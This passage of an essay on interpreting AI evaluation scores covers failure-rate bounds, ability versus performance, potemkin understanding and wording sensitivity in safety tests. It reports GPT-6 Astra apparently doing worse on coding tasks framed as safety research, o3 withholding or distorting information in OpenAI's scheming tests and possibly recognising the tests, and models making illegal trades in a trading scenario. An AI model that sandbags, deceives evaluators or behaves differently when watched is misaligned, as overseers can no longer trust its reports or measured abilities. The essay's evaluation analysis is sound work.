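upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Families passed without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
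|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 136 | 2.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that passed 136 randomly chosen families, as many as Humanity's First Exam contains, would probably fail fewer than 2.2% of the other families in the population they were drawn from, under the same testing conditions. One failure among the 136 would raise that bound to 3.4%. If the tester had also chosen the variants at random, the 2.2% bound would apply to new variants too, because a model can't fail individual variants more often than it fails families.

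The bound applies only within the population. It also doesn't strictly apply to the tests in the earlier sections, because their writers didn't draw families at random. For those tests, 2.2% would be a rough guide to how a model would do on more families from the same writers.

### Does a failure mean the ability is missing?

Kevin might misjudge a vase because the room is dark or someone is talking to him, even though he can still spot forgeries. Cognitive scientists call the underlying ability *competence* and what a person does on a given occasion *performance*. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) similarly argues that a single mistake doesn't show that an AI model lacks a capability, because models that learn from examples will make occasional mistakes. The paper instead uses a failure rate to measure the degree of capability.

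Harding and Sharadin turn this distinction into a definition. Roughly, a model has an ability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". The conditions include the wording of the prompt and the settings of the software. A model "tries" when the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at the task. This doesn't require the model to have intentions.

Their test for trying uses the same two kinds of change as an item family. Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it was adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" Now suppose the user had first told it to output 57 whatever the question. Its answer would still be right, but it wouldn't change when 23 became 24, so the 57 is no evidence that the model can add.

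To measure an ability, the tester discards outputs that weren't attempts and looks for the conditions that suit the model best:

ability = maxⱼ (successes under condition j ÷ attempts under condition j)

Worst-condition accuracy takes the minimum where this formula takes the maximum. By this definition, a model that solves nearly every problem under one wording and half under another has the ability, although its all-correct score may be below 50%. The low score still describes how the model performs for people who don't know the best wording.

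The definition can excuse too much. A model that gives different answers to equivalent wordings fails the test for trying, so the tester would throw those answers out. If half the wordings confuse a model, its remaining answers could look excellent. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. A tester who uses their method should always publish the number of answers removed.

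#### A model that did less than it could

A recent case shows why the distinction between ability and performance matters. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra coding tasks in two versions with the same technical content, one presented as AI safety research and the other as AI capabilities research. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026). The versions differed only in the names, comments and documentation in the code, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026).

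Someone who saw only the 10% would have underestimated the model. OpenAI also found that the gap was 5 points after removing open refusals, but only 0.75 points after removing every response whose recorded reasoning included even a brief ethical doubt. This method is close to Harding and Sharadin's procedure of discarding non-attempts, and the result suggests that the model had much the same ability in both versions. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the tasks that raised doubts may have differed from the rest in other ways.

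#### Slips and gaps

Jo and Wilson argue that testers should choose an explicit theory of capability before they interpret a score. Simple averaging already relies on a theory in which ability is average performance and every question is equally informative. In another theory, a model either has a skill or lacks it. A model with the skill still answers wrongly with probability s, and a model without it guesses right with probability g.

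This theory gives a way to calculate what a failure means. Suppose a model has the skills for 80% of the families in a test, slips on 5% of the items it can do, and guesses right on 25% of those it can't. If its slips and guesses are independent, its results on a family of four lead to these conclusions:

| Right answers out of four | Chance that the model has the skill |
|---|---|
| Four | 99.9% |
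| Three | 94% |
| Two | 20% |
| One | 0.4% |

All-correct scoring gives no credit for three right answers, yet in this example they are good evidence that the model has the skill. The calculation depends on misses being random, but Jo and Wilson warn that models' errors are often systematic. Repeating the missed variant, as described in the section on chance, can help distinguish a slip from a specific problem with that variant.

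#### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) are more willing to infer a lack of understanding from failure. They first explain why exams work for people. Someone who can define a haiku can nearly always recognise one, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few predictable ways. A person who thought the lines had five, eight and five syllables would get the definition wrong too. A *keystone* is their term for a set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they understand the concept. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, a model may pass a keystone without understanding the concept. They call this potemkin understanding.

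They tested seven models, all now old, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But after a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. When asked to decide whether something was an example, they were wrong about 27% of the time (reported as 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing).

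These results are a problem for any family whose variants all ask for the same kind of response. A model could correctly define slant rhyme for ten wordings of the question and still be unable to identify one in a poem. When Mancoridis and colleagues required correct classifications as well as a correct definition, performance on further classification questions improved only modestly.

It is less clear whether the models lacked understanding. Under the formal definition, a model misunderstands a concept if it misjudges a single example, and few people could meet that standard for sonnets. The researchers also use examples, rather than a measured human score, to argue that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. But the error rates are too high to dismiss as slips. In a separate test, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then misclassified it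 about 11% of the time, so some of their failures came from inconsistency rather than a stable wrong idea.

I think the most useful response is to describe the ability more narrowly, by saying that these models could define the concepts but couldn't dependably apply them. Nothing a tester would want to predict depends on whether we call this "understanding". Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same exam. They object to predicting anything else from that score.

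### Different claims need different evidence

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that different uses of a model call for different measures of its performance across prompts. Different claims about what a model can do also call for different measures, because one success is enough to establish some claims, while one failure is enough to refute others.

One verified success is usually enough to show that a model can do a particular dangerous thing. If a model writes a working attack on a piece of software, it has that ability, even if it failed under 50 other wordings. The tester has to rule out luck and copying, but luck is a realistic explanation only for simple outputs, such as a choice among four options. Harding and Sharadin suggest that for some harmful abilities, success in a single situation may be cause for concern. They also argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly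 makes it less likely to try, leaving the ability in place.

Showing that a dangerous ability is absent is much harder. Suppose a model fails all 3,000 independent attempts at a task. Its success rate could still be as high as 0.1%, and at that rate someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A determined attacker may also find a better prompt than the tester did.

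The claim *"the model does this dependably"* requires success throughout, so the all-correct score and pass^k are the right rules, along with a bound on the failures the test could have missed. A hospital that can tolerate one failure in a thousand families needs to test about 3,000 random families without a failure. If it has tested only 136, it can't yet make the claim, even if the model passed them all.

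A single failure refutes the claim that a model always refuses, but not the weaker claim that it nearly always refuses, which may be what a developer needs to know when comparing two training methods. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), training reduced the rate at which the o3 model deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information from 13% of tests to 0.4%. That is a large improvement, though the remaining failures show that the trained model still sometimes does this. OpenAI cautions that the models may also have behaved better because they recognised the tests.

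### Safety tests under different wordings

Claims about refusal are especially sensitive to wording. In *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior*, Aithos placed seven models in the role of a stock trader who receives an illegal tip, using 36 wordings of the scenario and running each 300 times. Three of the models never broke the law under some wordings but did so in 70% to 88% of runs under others. Anyone who had tested these models with only one of the wordings that produced no illegal trades would have concluded that they always refused. Changing just the name of the trader's firm from "Meridian Partners" to "Phoenix Asset Management" raised Llama 3.3's rate of illegal trading from 43% to 88%.

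The GPT and Claude models in the study never made the illegal trade. How much this shows depends on what one counts:

| Claim about | Independent evidence | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| More runs of the same 36 wordings | 10,800 runs | 0.03% of runs |
| New wordings of the same scenario | 36 wordings | 8% of wordings |
| Other temptations to break the law | One scenario | No useful bound |

In the second row, the 36 wordings are assumed to be a random sample, and a wording counts as a failure if it produces any violation in 300 runs. All 36 belong to a single family, so they provide almost no evidence for the third row. Aithos likewise concludes that the clean record doesn't establish general robustness.

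A small five-day project in 2026 looked for similar effects in tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers used GPT-4o mini to write 26 variations of each prompt. Some changed the formatting or added typos, while others changed the tone or presented the request as hypothetical. The researchers tested 14 models, running each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times.

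The results were noisy. More capable models weren't consistently steadier, and deeper changes to the prompt didn't consistently have larger effects than superficial ones. On the sycophancy test, rewording changed almost every model's score more than repeating the original prompt did, but this was less clear on the other two tests. The most consistent effect came from presenting a request as hypothetical, which increased sycophancy. More capable models were less prone to it, though a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that trend.

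The design was unlikely to produce clear results. With four attempts at a variation, a yes-or-no measure such as honesty has a standard error of up to 25 percentage points. The project also had only two original prompts each for honesty and persuasion, and three for sycophancy. By the zero-failure formula, even a model that was honest under every variation of both honesty prompts could fail on up to 78% of other prompts. The project gives some reason to vary the wording of safety tests, but it can't show which models are robust without many more original prompts.

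### How to word the claim

*Construct validity* is how well a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered evidence of it. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas. The reviewers use GSM8K, the source of the Janet problem, as a worked example. They judge it generally valid for grade-school mathematics, though they note that models have probably seen some of its questions in training. They are less comfortable with treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning, because the test also depends on reading comprehension and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

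A well-supported claim names the population of questions, the scoring rule and the conditions of the test. These are examples for results from this and earlier sections:

| Result | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra scores 92.4% on Humanity's First Exam | "Without tools, Astra earned 92.4% of the credit for answering all four versions of an easy question correctly in four attempts each." | "Astra gets 92.4% of everyday questions right." |
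| A model passes 136 families drawn at random from a company's customer questions | "With 95% confidence, it would fail fewer than 2.2% of such families." | "It never fails our customers." |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets every variant right in 35.3% of DynaMath's families | "It solved all ten versions of about a third of these problems." | "It can't do the other two-thirds." |
| GPT-5 makes no illegal trades in the Aithos study | "It made no illegal trade in 300 runs of each of 36 wordings of one scenario." | "It won't break the law." |
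| GPT-6 Astra completes 10% of the graded items in safety research tasks | "It completed 10% when the tasks were presented as safety research." | "It is capable of completing only 10%." |

The supported claims are longer and may be less suitable for advertising, but the right evidence could broaden each of them. To claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't solve the remaining DynaMath problems, a tester would have to show that it still failed with repeated attempts, other prompts and a calculator. To claim that GPT-5 resists temptation in general, the tester would need hundreds of different scenarios, ideally ones that a model couldn't distinguish from real work.
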